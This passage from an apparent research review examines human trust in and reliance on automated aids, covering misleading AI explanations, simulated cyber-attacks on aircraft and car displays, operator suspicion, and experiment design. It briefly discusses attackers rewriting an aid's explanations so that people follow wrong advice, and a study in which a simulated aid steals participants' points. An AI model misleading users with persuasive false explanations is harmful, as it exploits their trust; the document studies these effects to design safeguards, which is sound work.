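Total inappropriate reliance is the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates. The often-quoted reduction of up to 38% is the best result for supporting explanations at low trust, when the main danger is rejecting good advice. The 10–23% reduction in overreliance is more relevant to the harm that misleading explanations cause. Showing explanations on every problem generally worked less well, and doing so with supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

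On the science questions, making highly trusting participants wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced inappropriate reliance. Showing participants with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help them.

These comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations could change later trust ratings. The moments that Srinivasan and Thomason compared may therefore have come from somewhat different mixes of people in each group. But the pattern held when they replaced the simulated aid with a real language model. At high trust, overreliance was 42% with adaptive explanations and 56% without them.

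Srinivasan and Thomason did not test any of this against deliberate manipulation. The simulated aid's errors were random, and the language model's errors arose naturally. Nobody chose the errors or the accompanying explanations to mislead participants.

The method may not stop an attacker. Participants in Fan and colleagues' study rated their trust in wrong answers at an average of 4.38 out of 7, or about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings are not quite equivalent to the method's, because they measure trust in a single answer rather than in the aid as a whole. But someone at 5.6 would get neither a counter-explanation nor a pause. An attacker only needs people to trust the aid enough to follow it, and that may be well below the level that triggers a safeguard.

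The aid also needs an estimate of how much people trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of answers instead of asking participants, but their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with participants' own ratings and was poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which gave them a chance to lower their trust after bad advice. Without that feedback, a persuasive explanation could keep both their trust and their ratings at normal-looking levels.

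Another weakness of counter-explanations is that an attacker who can rewrite the aid's explanations can presumably rewrite the counter-explanations too. A pause is harder to subvert if separate software enforces it, but it helps only people who can find the error in that time. Most of Fan and colleagues' participants relied on the explanation, so ten more seconds with the same misleading text might not help them. They would probably need a source that the attacker does not control. Fan and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar safeguard that checks every citation and figure in an explanation against outside documents and marks those that fail.

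## Cyber-attacks on vehicles and aircraft

As far as participants could tell, the attacked bird classifier was just making mistakes. Pilots and drivers, however, may believe that someone is interfering with their equipment, because it behaves oddly or because somebody warns them. That belief might change how much they rely on the equipment, beyond any effect of the malfunction itself.

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to expect this. When a hydraulic system leaks, pilots can expect an alert for low pressure, perhaps followed by one for low fluid, and they have a procedure to follow. During an attack, they don't know which readings to believe or what will go wrong next, and the attacker may be counting on them to follow the procedure.

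Pilots who believe they are under attack also have a reason to doubt instruments that still seem to work. A worn part usually affects one instrument, but an attacker could affect several, as could defective software shared by the ice and fuel lights.

### Suspicion and low trust

In *The construct of suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) review research on suspicion from fields such as psychology, marketing and neurology. They define suspicion as uncertainty, perceived malicious intent, and extra mental effort to explain what is going on, all occurring at the same time.

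Low trust differs from suspicion because it can be a settled opinion, whereas a suspicious operator is undecided and looking for more information. An operator who distrusts an aid may switch it off without investigating further. An operator who is certain that an attacker controls the aid is also no longer suspicious in this sense. Bobko and colleagues propose that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. If they are right, suspicion should first lead to checking and slower decisions, and should change reliance only once the operator reaches a conclusion.

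Researchers usually measure suspicion with 20 statements, such as "I felt like I was being taken advantage of", and average the answers. The average does not quite match the definition, which requires all three components together. On a seven-point version of the scale, an operator who is very uncertain and thinking hard about an ordinary software bug could give the lowest rating to every statement about malice and still average about 4.5, above the midpoint.

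Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017), in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report*, describe an experiment that used this version. 261 students chose routes for a military convoy with advice from an automated aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked the aid. Over six test trials, each student's aid recommended the best of three routes every time, the worst every time, or a mixture. Suspicion was generally highest among students who always got the worst advice, although the researchers had expected the mixture to cause the most because it was the least predictable. The type of advice accounted for 5% of the variance in overall suspicion and 11% of the variance in perceived malice.

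Calhoun and colleagues conclude that the quality of advice matters more than its consistency. But each student completed the scale only once, and a third of them did so after a single test trial, when mixed advice could hardly have seemed inconsistent. Always recommending the worst route is also an unusual malfunction. An aid that picked routes at random would have a 1 in 729 chance of choosing the worst one six times in a row, so students may reasonably have taken such advice as a sign of sabotage.

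Every student received the warning, so the experiment cannot show the warning's effect. It does show that suspicion ratings rise when an aid's advice gets worse, so those ratings are hard to use as evidence that suspicion itself affects performance.

### Officers supervising an unmanned ground vehicle

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied how 32 Air Force officers responded to attacks on an unmanned ground vehicle in simulated missions (*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*). An aid called the Sentinel was supposed to detect attacks and alert the officer. The eight scenarios included attacks with an alert, attacks that the Sentinel missed, and false alarms. The researchers scored the officer and the Sentinel as a team, by how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took.

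Officers became more suspicious when there was an attack, whether or not they received an alert, but not when the Sentinel gave a false alarm. When it missed an attack, officers looked for more information and took longer to respond, and their decisions varied widely. Gay and colleagues classed 17.2% of responses to missed attacks as less desirable and 21.9% as overreliance, and classed 95.3% of responses to false alarms as highly desirable.

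These percentages correspond to 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, which suggests that each officer faced two scenarios of each kind. Two false alarms are too few to show whether officers would start ignoring the Sentinel over time. The contrast still suggests that officers could check and dismiss a false alarm, while some kept relying on the Sentinel when it stayed silent during an attack on the vehicle.

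Across the experiment, team performance was worse when suspicion was higher. Suspicion may not have caused the worse performance, because an attack can both raise suspicion and make the right decision harder to find. The invented scores below show how misleading the overall relationship could be. Each cell gives the average performance score and the number of responses.

| | Low suspicion | High suspicion |
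|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 (80 responses) | 92 (20 responses) |
| Attack | 65 (20 responses) | 75 (80 responses) |
| All responses | 85 | 78 |

Suspicious officers do better than the others in both kinds of scenario, but they do worse overall because most of their responses come from the harder kind. Comparing officers within the same scenario would remove this problem, but it would not rule out that struggling made officers suspicious.

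Another difficulty is that slow responses lower the performance score, and suspicion by definition involves extra thought, which takes time. A suspicious officer who decided correctly after careful checking could therefore score worse than one who guessed correctly at once.

The results on response time are also hard to reconcile. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay's dissertation on the same line of research, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this means that more suspicious officers responded faster, whereas the article describes suspicious officers taking longer when the Sentinel missed an attack. The two accounts would agree if the dissertation scored response time so that higher values meant faster responses. Otherwise, the dissertation implies that haste explains the poor performance,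 while the article implies that delay does.

In a later University of Virginia project, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), pilots chose how to recover from simulated attacks on unmanned aircraft. The report recommends that operators remain appropriately suspicious even without an alert. That would be poor advice if suspicion itself caused the bad decisions, but good advice if the attacks caused both the suspicion and the bad decisions. To find out which is true, experimenters would have to raise suspicion in some officers and not others, perhaps through the mission briefing, and then give everyone the same attacks and alerts.

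### Pilots with a false navigation reading

Gontar and colleagues came closer to this by varying the attack and the warning separately. They had 22 male pilots fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator, and told them the study was about cockpit design. For one group, an instrument falsely indicated that the aircraft had passed a radio beacon still eight nautical miles ahead. The other group's instruments worked normally. The correct response was to keep going and turn 3.8 miles before the beacon. Pilots could check their position in other ways.

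Each pilot flew the approach five times, but only two flights counted. On one of these, an air traffic controller warned that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and allowed no further radio contact. The table gives the results for the four combinations. Workload is scored from 0 to 100, and the gaze figures cover the 25 seconds after the attack began or would have begun.

| | No attack, no warning | No attack, warning | Attack, no warning | Attack, warning |
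|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 24 | 37 | 49 | 42 |
| Share of gaze on navigation instruments | 27% | 23% | 47% | 39% |
| Correct turns | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Without a warning, pilots under attack reported twice the workload of the other group and less trust in the aircraft's systems (4.0 against 5.5 out of 7). They also directed 35% of their gaze at the basic flying instruments, such as those for speed and altitude, compared with 60% in the other group.

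Six of the ten pilots relied on the false reading and turned in the wrong place, despite their low trust ratings. The pilots gave these ratings after the flight, so they may still have trusted the instrument when they turned. More than half of the group thought they had overshot the beacon and turned immediately. According to Gontar and colleagues, pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to solve the problem.

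Comparisons between the two groups are uncertain because the groups were, by chance, very different. Pilots in the attack group were on average ten years older and had flown about 6,100 hours, compared with 950 in the other group. Experience should have helped them fly the approach, so it probably doesn't explain their wrong turns, but it could have affected how they rated trust and workload. The significance test on turns (*p* = 0.04) also treats each pilot's two flights as independent, which overstates the evidence.

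The groups differed in experience, so it is safer to compare each group with itself. Among pilots whose instruments worked normally, the false warning of a possible attack raised workload by 13 points and cut the share of gaze on the basic flying instruments from 60% to 39%. However, the controller had also cut off radio contact, and no pilot heard a similar warning about an ordinary fault, so any alarming message might have had the same effect.

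The warning seems to have helped pilots who saw the false reading. Three more of them turned correctly with the warning than without it, and workload fell by 7 points, although that drop was significant only on a one-sided test. If the improvement in turns is real, the warning reduced reliance on an instrument that was giving a false reading. But with ten pilots, three extra correct turns would give a *p* value of 0.25 even if none did worse after a warning. In the other group, three pilots turned wrongly after the false warning and none did without it, a difference with the same *p* value.

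Pilots also saw the false reading twice, on separate flights. A pilot who had already heard the explanation of the attack may have remembered it on the flight without a warning, which would make the warning look less useful than it was.

The warning had almost no effect on trust averaged over both groups. If it raised trust among pilots under attack by explaining the strange reading, it must have lowered trust about as much among the other pilots. The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but not conclusive (*p* = 0.12).

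### A mistake or a theft

An aid can also seem malicious without an outside attacker. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (Clark, 2018), from the Naval Postgraduate School, compared failures of competence, when the aid makes a mistake, with failures of integrity, when it appears to act dishonestly. A conference presentation of the work, *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* (2018), describes the task. Each of 106 participants earned points in visual searches with an automated teammate called BRIAN. They could then invest points in BRIAN, which decided how to share any profit. Participants lost everything they had invested to an error in the competence condition, while BRIAN stole it in the integrity condition.

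Participants lost all their invested points in both conditions, so this is a much cleaner comparison of causes than most. Average trust was significantly lower after the theft. Participants' trust ratings matched their investments better than they matched their reliance on BRIAN. The two conditions differed more among people who invested more.

Clark suggests that investment may be the better gauge of trust. Participants may also have judged BRIAN separately on each task. Its theft of points was a good reason not to invest again, but little evidence of whether it could find a target in a picture, so someone could keep accepting its help with the searches without being inconsistent.

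Although the past loss was the same in both conditions, participants may also have expected more losses after the theft, because a thief may well steal again while a single error could be bad luck. If so, they lowered their trust because of that expectation, and not necessarily because they objected to the motive.

Another trust game produced a different ranking. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues paired people with a human or machine teammate that lacked ability, benevolence or integrity, and the failures of ability had the largest effect. Dishonesty therefore does not always do more damage than incompetence. Which matters more may depend on the teammate's role and how serious the consequences of each failure are.

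### Drivers and passengers in automated cars

In the driving simulator study *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), 38 participants experienced two failures in an automated car. In one, the turn signals silently disappeared from the displays. In the other, ransomware, malicious software that demands payment, appeared on the car's screen. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022) evidently reports the same experiment. Trust fell after both failures, especially after the ransomware.

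The failures differed in visibility, so this is not purely a comparison between a fault and an attack. A driver may not notice a missing turn signal, but a ransom demand is hard to overlook. Drivers might have lost just as much trust if the screen had frozen with an ordinary error message.

In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) put 50 people in the passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi. Each took three rides, in varying order. One ride was normal. On another, an attack made the car change its route without explanation. On the third, a ransom demand locked the tablet that passengers used to follow the trip. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

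| | Normal ride | Unexplained route change | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Trust was significantly lower after either attack than after the normal ride, but did not differ significantly between the two attacks. Alam and colleagues infer that once something has violated trust, a more severe violation does little further damage in the short term. Alternatively, the obvious sign of an attacker on the tablet may have added little to the effect of the malfunction. The experiment can't establish either explanation because the attacks caused different problems, a wrong route in one and a locked tablet in the other. The route change might have worried passengers more than the locked tablet if they had known that an attacker caused it.

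Perceived safety and intention to use the service did fall significantly further after the ransom demand. Visible hostility may therefore affect people's sense of safety more than their trust in the driving system. These results are all ratings of how passengers felt about the service, so they don't show whether passengers would have tried to stop the car or avoided the next ride.

### The same malfunction with two explanations

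To measure how the believed cause of a malfunction affects reliance, an experimenter could show everyone the same malfunction and vary only the explanation. In Gontar and colleagues' simulator, every pilot would see the false beacon reading at the same point in the flight. The controller would tell one group that the beacon had a fault and the other that someone had tampered with it, in messages of equal length and urgency. The experimenter would then record whether pilots used the reading, how often they checked other instruments, and whether they used the beacon again after hearing that it was working.

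Pilots who hear about tampering may expect more to go wrong. To test this, the controller could tell half of each group that engineers had checked every other system and found no problem. If tampering reduced reliance only among pilots who weren't told this, the likely reason would be that they expected further trouble. If it reduced reliance equally among pilots who were told this and believed it, the idea of a hostile person would seem to matter in itself.

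The sabotage experiment that Lee and See cite directly tested whether the believed cause of a fault matters, but they report a result for trust rather than reliance. Clark's experiment is the closest match for a failure of the aid's own integrity, because the loss was the same in both conditions. The comparison of warned and unwarned pilots who saw the same false reading is the closest match for an outside attack. It had no group that was told about an ordinary fault, so the warning may have helped because pilots learned that something was wrong, whatever the cause.

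A repeat would also need many more pilots. If 40% turned correctly with one explanation and 70% with the other, it would need about 42 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

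## How the experiments isolate one perturbation

A fault in a real cockpit changes several things at once. The pilot may hear more alerts, spend more time checking gauges and start to doubt other instruments. To find out which change affects reliance, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant. No experiment described so far fully does this, and the table lists a rival explanation that each one has not ruled out.

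| Experiment | Varied | Held equal | Measured | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jieun Lee, pasteurization plant | Constant or random errors in pump and display | Task and operators | Trust, time in automatic mode | The random errors were also smaller |
| Dixon and colleagues, gauge | False alarms or misses | 32 errors in 80 trials | Tracking, response time, answers | Students read the gauge early to prepare for the next alert |
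| Wiczorek and colleagues, digit search | Accuracy of red or green cues | Accuracy of the other cue | Shift from unaided cut-off | Too few people to detect a small effect of green-cue errors on compliance |
| Sanchez, harvester | Timing and main type of errors | 11 errors, one acre per error | Looking out, final trust | Late errors followed half an hour of perfect warnings |
| Ebinger and colleagues, motorway | Early or late swerves | Number and severity of swerves | Trust during the drive, gaze | Earlier drives had already shaped opinions |
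| Ross, building search | Reliability of the companion aid | Reliability of the other aid | Agreement, trust | Coping with the poor aid took attention from the good one |
| Lu and colleagues, birds | Which photographs the attacks hit | Five attacks, same ten test photographs | Agreement, switching, trust | People notice more errors on easy photographs |
| Anthis and colleagues, diagrams | Errors on easy or hard diagrams | Number of errors, all visible | Bids for the tool | Lower bids on some diagrams and higher bids on others cancelled out |
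| Li and Yin, feature scores | Explanations | Advice | Decisions, ratings | Ratings stayed the same because nobody had an ordinary explanation to compare |
| Fan and colleagues, persuasive text | Right or wrong answers | Templates for the explanations | Trust in each answer | The answer and its explanation changed together |
| Clark, theft of points | Mistake or theft | Points lost | Trust, investment, reliance | Participants expected more thefts |
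| Gontar and colleagues, approach to Munich | False reading, warning of an attack | Flight task | Turns, gaze, workload, trust | Any alarming message might have had the same effect |

### Matching errors, predictive values and costs

Some of these gaps come from small budgets, but others are mathematically unavoidable. An alerting aid's shares of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections add up to 100%, so three numbers are enough to determine all four. If an experimenter fixes the base rate of events and both predictive values, the four shares are fixed too. Two aids with different mixes of errors must therefore differ in at least one predictive value, unless their base rates differ.

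In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search sonar images for mines with an aid at two settings. Each setting covered 100 images, half of them with a mine. The predictive values below are calculated from the counts, and the last row assumes that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the carburettor example.

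| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| Reliability | 83% | 83% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | about 2 | about 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 79% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 88% |
| Total cost of errors | 105 | 57 |

The experimenters matched the number of errors and the aid's sensitivity, so the predictive values had to move in opposite directions. The total harm from errors would also differ in any setting where a miss is worse than a false alarm. An experimenter could match the harm instead, but only by letting the number of errors differ. Sanchez avoided this conflict by making every error result in the loss of one acre, which would be possible with few real aids.

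The number of alerts can also differ between settings with matched errors. The aid gave 45 alerts at one setting and 57 at the other. Participants who did not know the setting reported mines more readily when there were more false alarms. They may have changed how they weighed the evidence, but they would also have reported more mines if they had accepted the same share of alerts at both settings. Participants who knew the setting showed no significant shift.

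Which factors an experiment should match depends on the research question. To test whether people respond to alerts as an ideal operator would, it makes sense to hold one predictive value equal across conditions and vary the other. To compare the effects of false alarms and misses themselves, it makes more sense to match their number and severity.

### When it pays to follow every alarm

Payoffs can also determine whether a perturbation affects behaviour at all. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave 60 students a simulated mining job. Students earned 3 minerals a second by keeping the mouse inside a moving box, which represented a drill. A second, hidden window showed a cart, and students had to open the window before they could respond. Pressing the space bar earned 100 minerals if the cart was red and lost 50 if it was blue.

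An aid chimed when it detected a full cart. Each student had one of four aids, all with the same sensitivity (2.32) but different thresholds. The aids' hit rates were 91%, 85%, 75% and 67%, and their false-alarm rates were 15%, 10%, 5% and 3%, respectively. If false alarms reduced compliance, students whose aid had a 15% false-alarm rate should have ignored more chimes than students whose aid had a 3% rate.

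Students opened the window after about 97% of chimes, with no significant difference between the groups. The groups also responded equally fast and checked about equally often when there had been no chime. The only clear difference was that students who heard more chimes made more checks in response to them. Zuniga and colleagues concluded that the students ignored how good the aid was and followed the alarm rate.

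That last difference adds little, because anyone who responds to nearly every chime will check more often when there are more chimes. The main finding is the steady response rate, which the rewards explain well. If a check takes two seconds, the student loses 6 minerals of drilling, while finding a full cart earns 100. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a full cart is above 6%. More than half of the chimes were correct in every group, so every student's best policy was to follow all of them.

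Zuniga and colleagues also blame the lack of a real penalty for following a false alarm. They built a computer model of the task that learns by reward alone, with no memory of the aid's past errors. The model closely reproduced the number of checks after chimes, but fitting only four groups is not a demanding test. They planned further experiments that penalize checking more heavily, which would test the model better.

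The experiment therefore does not show that people are insensitive to false alarms. False alarms did delay responses by more than a second in Dixon and colleagues' task, where judging an alert required mental arithmetic. A null result is informative only if a sensible operator would have behaved differently in the two conditions. Experimenters can work out whether a sensible operator would do so from the rewards before they recruit anyone.

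### Separate groups or the same people twice

An experimenter can give each version of an aid to a different group or have everyone use all the versions. Separate groups may differ by chance, as the pilots in Gontar and colleagues' study did in age and flying experience. Having everyone use all the versions removes such differences and requires fewer people. If people's scores with two versions correlate at 0.5, this design needs about a quarter as many people for the same precision.

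The drawback is that people change during the experiment. Knocton and colleagues' participants were right on 70% of images in their first unaided block and 84% in a later unaided block. With the aid, they were right on 81% or 82%, depending on the setting. If the first block had been the only unaided one, the aid would have seemed to raise accuracy by more than 10 points, but the later unaided result suggests that the improvement came from practice.

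Knocton and colleagues had half of each group start with one setting and half with the other, so practice affected both settings equally on average. This method, called counterbalancing, does not remove every order effect. Suppose frequent false alarms make people distrust an aid for the rest of the session, while misses have no lasting effect. People who start with the false-alarm-prone setting will then still distrust the aid when they switch to the other setting, and the difference between the settings will look too small. Testing each setting on a separate group is safer when the perturbation might have lasting effects.

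### During the perturbation and after it

When one group's aid is failing, the two groups see different advice, so their reliance is hard to compare. Lu and colleagues therefore ended the experiment with ten photographs that the classifier labelled correctly for everyone. Any difference between the groups on those photographs had to come from what they had experienced earlier.

An error-free test phase also has a drawback, because the aid's correct answers can repair trust while the experimenter is measuring the damage. By the benchmark used for the bird classifier, a participant who noticed all five errors should have expected 67% accuracy before the test phase and 79% after it. Lu and colleagues collected the final trust rating after the test phase's ten correct answers, which may be one reason the difference in trust was only marginally significant. A shorter test phase, or a trust rating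 at its start, would lose less of the effect.

Time-series analysis instead follows people through the perturbation. Trust on each trial depends partly on trust on the previous one, so an analysis that ignored the previous trial could attribute an earlier loss of trust to the current fault. Lee and Moray's equation separates the current fault's effect from this carryover, and it can also distinguish a brief fault from a continuing one. However, anything else that changes at the same time as the fault, such as fatigue or practice, can look like an effect of the fault.

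Many ratings from a few people also contain less information than their number suggests. If *n* people each give *m* ratings, and two ratings by the same person correlate at *ρ*, then for comparing people the data are worth about

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ratings. Jieun Lee had 324 ratings from nine people. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 18. Repeated ratings are more useful for measuring how each person's trust changes, provided that the analysis keeps track of who gave which rating.

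### What agreement and switch fractions miss

Experimenters can separate the advice's influence from what a person already believed by asking for an answer before and after the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. Answering first may itself change reliance, because it makes people think about the case before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis report that interventions that force people to think tend to improve reliance, so these experiments may underestimate how much bad advice people accept in ordinary work.

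They object mainly that neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction accounts for who was right, as the doctor example showed. The switch fraction also leaves out anyone who agreed with the aid at first and then changed their mind, perhaps because a strange explanation put them off.

Measures that take correctness into account can have a different problem. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of cases where the person and the aid initially disagreed. Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 two-choice cases and, when wrong advice contradicts a right answer, follows it half the time. Suppose also, as the table does, that the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

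| Aid's reliability | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the person was right | 35 | 7 |
| Disagreements where the aid was right | 15 | 27 |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Overreliance, as a share of all disagreements | 35% | 10% |
| Overreliance, as a share of wrong advice that contradicted a right answer | 50% | 50% |

This person is equally easy to mislead in both columns, but overreliance as calculated by the review's formula falls by more than two-thirds as the aid improves. An experiment that varies reliability should therefore use both the figure in the last row and the share of wrong answers that people corrected after good advice.

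Raees and Papangelis also point out that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. A single figure for a whole session would not distinguish a person who gradually stopped using an aid from one who used it half the time throughout.

### People who always follow or always ignore an aid

An average over people can mislead in the same way. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students do 100 ten-second trials in which they tracked a target and looked for people in drone photographs, but could see only one task at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and was right 70% of the time when it announced "danger" and 84% of the time when it announced "safe".

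Schuler and Yang measured blind compliance, the share of alerts after which a student reported a threat without looking at the photographs. On average, it rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last. Hardly any student came to accept about half of the alerts without checking, so the average does not describe the typical student.

| Blind compliance | First quarter | Last quarter |
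|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 4 students | 16 students |
| Between 10% and 90% | 18 students | 10 students |
| Below 10% | 19 students | 15 students |

By the end, three in four students almost always or almost never followed alerts blindly. (Schuler and Yang's text swaps the 16 and the 15, but this hardly matters.) Each quarter contained only seven or eight alerts on average, so "above 90%" usually meant all of them. A student who would blindly follow 80% of alerts in the long run has about a one in five chance of following seven in a row, so some of these students may have been less extreme than they looked.

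Extreme strategies, such as always accepting alerts or always checking them, can be reasonable. If every alert is equally likely to be correct and the rewards stay the same, the best response to one alert is the best response to all of them. Students who accepted every alert had more time for tracking, while those who always checked could catch the false alarms.

The same average change in reliance can therefore reflect a small change in every operator or a large change in a few. If a burst of false alarms lowers average blind compliance from 54% to 44%, all 41 students may have become slightly more careful, or four of them may have gone from following every alert to following none while the other 37 did not change.

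Readers can sometimes tell from the published figures that an average hides a split between individuals. In the last quarter, blind compliance averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation at that average is about 50 points, which a group can reach only if everyone is at 0% or 100%. Experimenters could avoid the problem by plotting each person's result. Such a plot would also have revealed the people in Jieun Lee's plant who never changed modes.

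### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require large samples, and the bird experiment is a useful example because its main effect was small. The choice of photographs to attack accounted for 2.1% of the variance in the agreement fraction (η² = 0.021) among 225 people. To plan a repeat, we first convert this into a ratio of explained to unexplained variance:

*f*² = η² / (1 − η²) = 0.021 / 0.979 = 0.0215

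Multiplying 0.0215 by the number of people, 225, gives 4.83. Its square root, 2.20, is the expected difference between the groups in standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, so the result will be significant unless chance lowers the difference by more than 0.24 standard errors. The probability of a significant result, called the power, is about 59%.

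A repeat with the same number of people would fail to find a significant difference about two times in five, even if the effect were as large as published. A power of 80% requires about 366 people, enough to make the expected difference 2.80 standard errors.

Even 366 may be too few, because published effects tend to be too large. Suppose the true effect of the attacks on easy photographs was to lower agreement by 0.15 standard deviations, about half the published difference. With 225 people, chance would typically move the estimate by about 0.13. Only estimates above about 0.26 would be statistically significant, and about one experiment in five would produce one. The average estimate in those experiments would be 0.34, more than twice the true difference.

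If journals publish mainly significant results, readers see mostly the experiments in which chance enlarged the effect. The same bias arises within a single study when researchers measure several outcomes and emphasise the one that reached significance. If the true difference is 0.15, a repeat with 366 people would have only 30% power to detect it, and 80% power would require about 1,400 people. The bird experiment may or may not overstate its effect, so a repeat should be large enough to detect a smaller one.

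### An Army experiment that missed its effect

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory ran into this difficulty in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They wanted a reliable way to raise or lower drone operators' trust for later experiments on fatigue. Earlier studies led them to expect a difference of 1.0 standard deviations between a good aid and a poor one, and they planned to test 34 people. The pandemic interrupted recruitment, and they tested 22.

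Trained Army operators flew a one-hour mission in a realistic simulator. Their main task was to find an important target in a busy civilian area. They also tested a new aid that reported the location of enemy armoured vehicles, and had to confirm or deny each report. The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11, and its errors were false alarms.

After the mission, the two groups did not differ significantly on either of two trust questionnaires. (For one of them, the report gives *t* = 3.0 with *p* = 0.77, but *t* was probably 0.30, because 3.0 would have been highly significant.) The difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations.

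The full questionnaires showed no difference between operators with the better aid and those with the worse one. In one-tailed tests of single statements, operators with the better aid agreed more strongly with two: that the aid analysed problems consistently, and that they believed it over themselves when uncertain. An analysis that took fatigue into account also found more trust in the better aid, especially among the most tired operators. But it divided 22 people into six combinations of accuracy and fatigue, with fewer than four people in each on average, so at best it is a reason to run another experiment.

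With 22 people, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large difference that Wilson and colleagues expected, so it does not show that reliability has no effect on trained operators. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the questionnaire results runs from about −0.7 to just under 1.0 standard deviations, so a fairly large effect is still possible.

The earlier studies may have overstated the effect, but they also used larger perturbations. One experiment that served as a model compared aids that were 87.5% and 56.25% reliable, and in two others reliability went from 100% down to 60%. The Army's aids differed by only 20 percentage points. If an aid gave ten reports in an hour, an operator would have seen either one false alarm or three, which is little evidence for judging its reliability. Operators also had to verify every report, so a false alarm may have added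 little work, much as in the mining task.

Wilson and colleagues could have distinguished some of these explanations by asking operators how often the aid had been wrong. If both groups had given the same estimate, that would have meant they had not noticed the perturbation, and if their estimates had differed but their trust had not, that would have meant they had noticed but were not concerned. The researchers also recorded how operators used the aid, including how often they clicked on its suggested targets, but reported no results from these records, so the experiment does not show whether operators relied less on the poorer aid.
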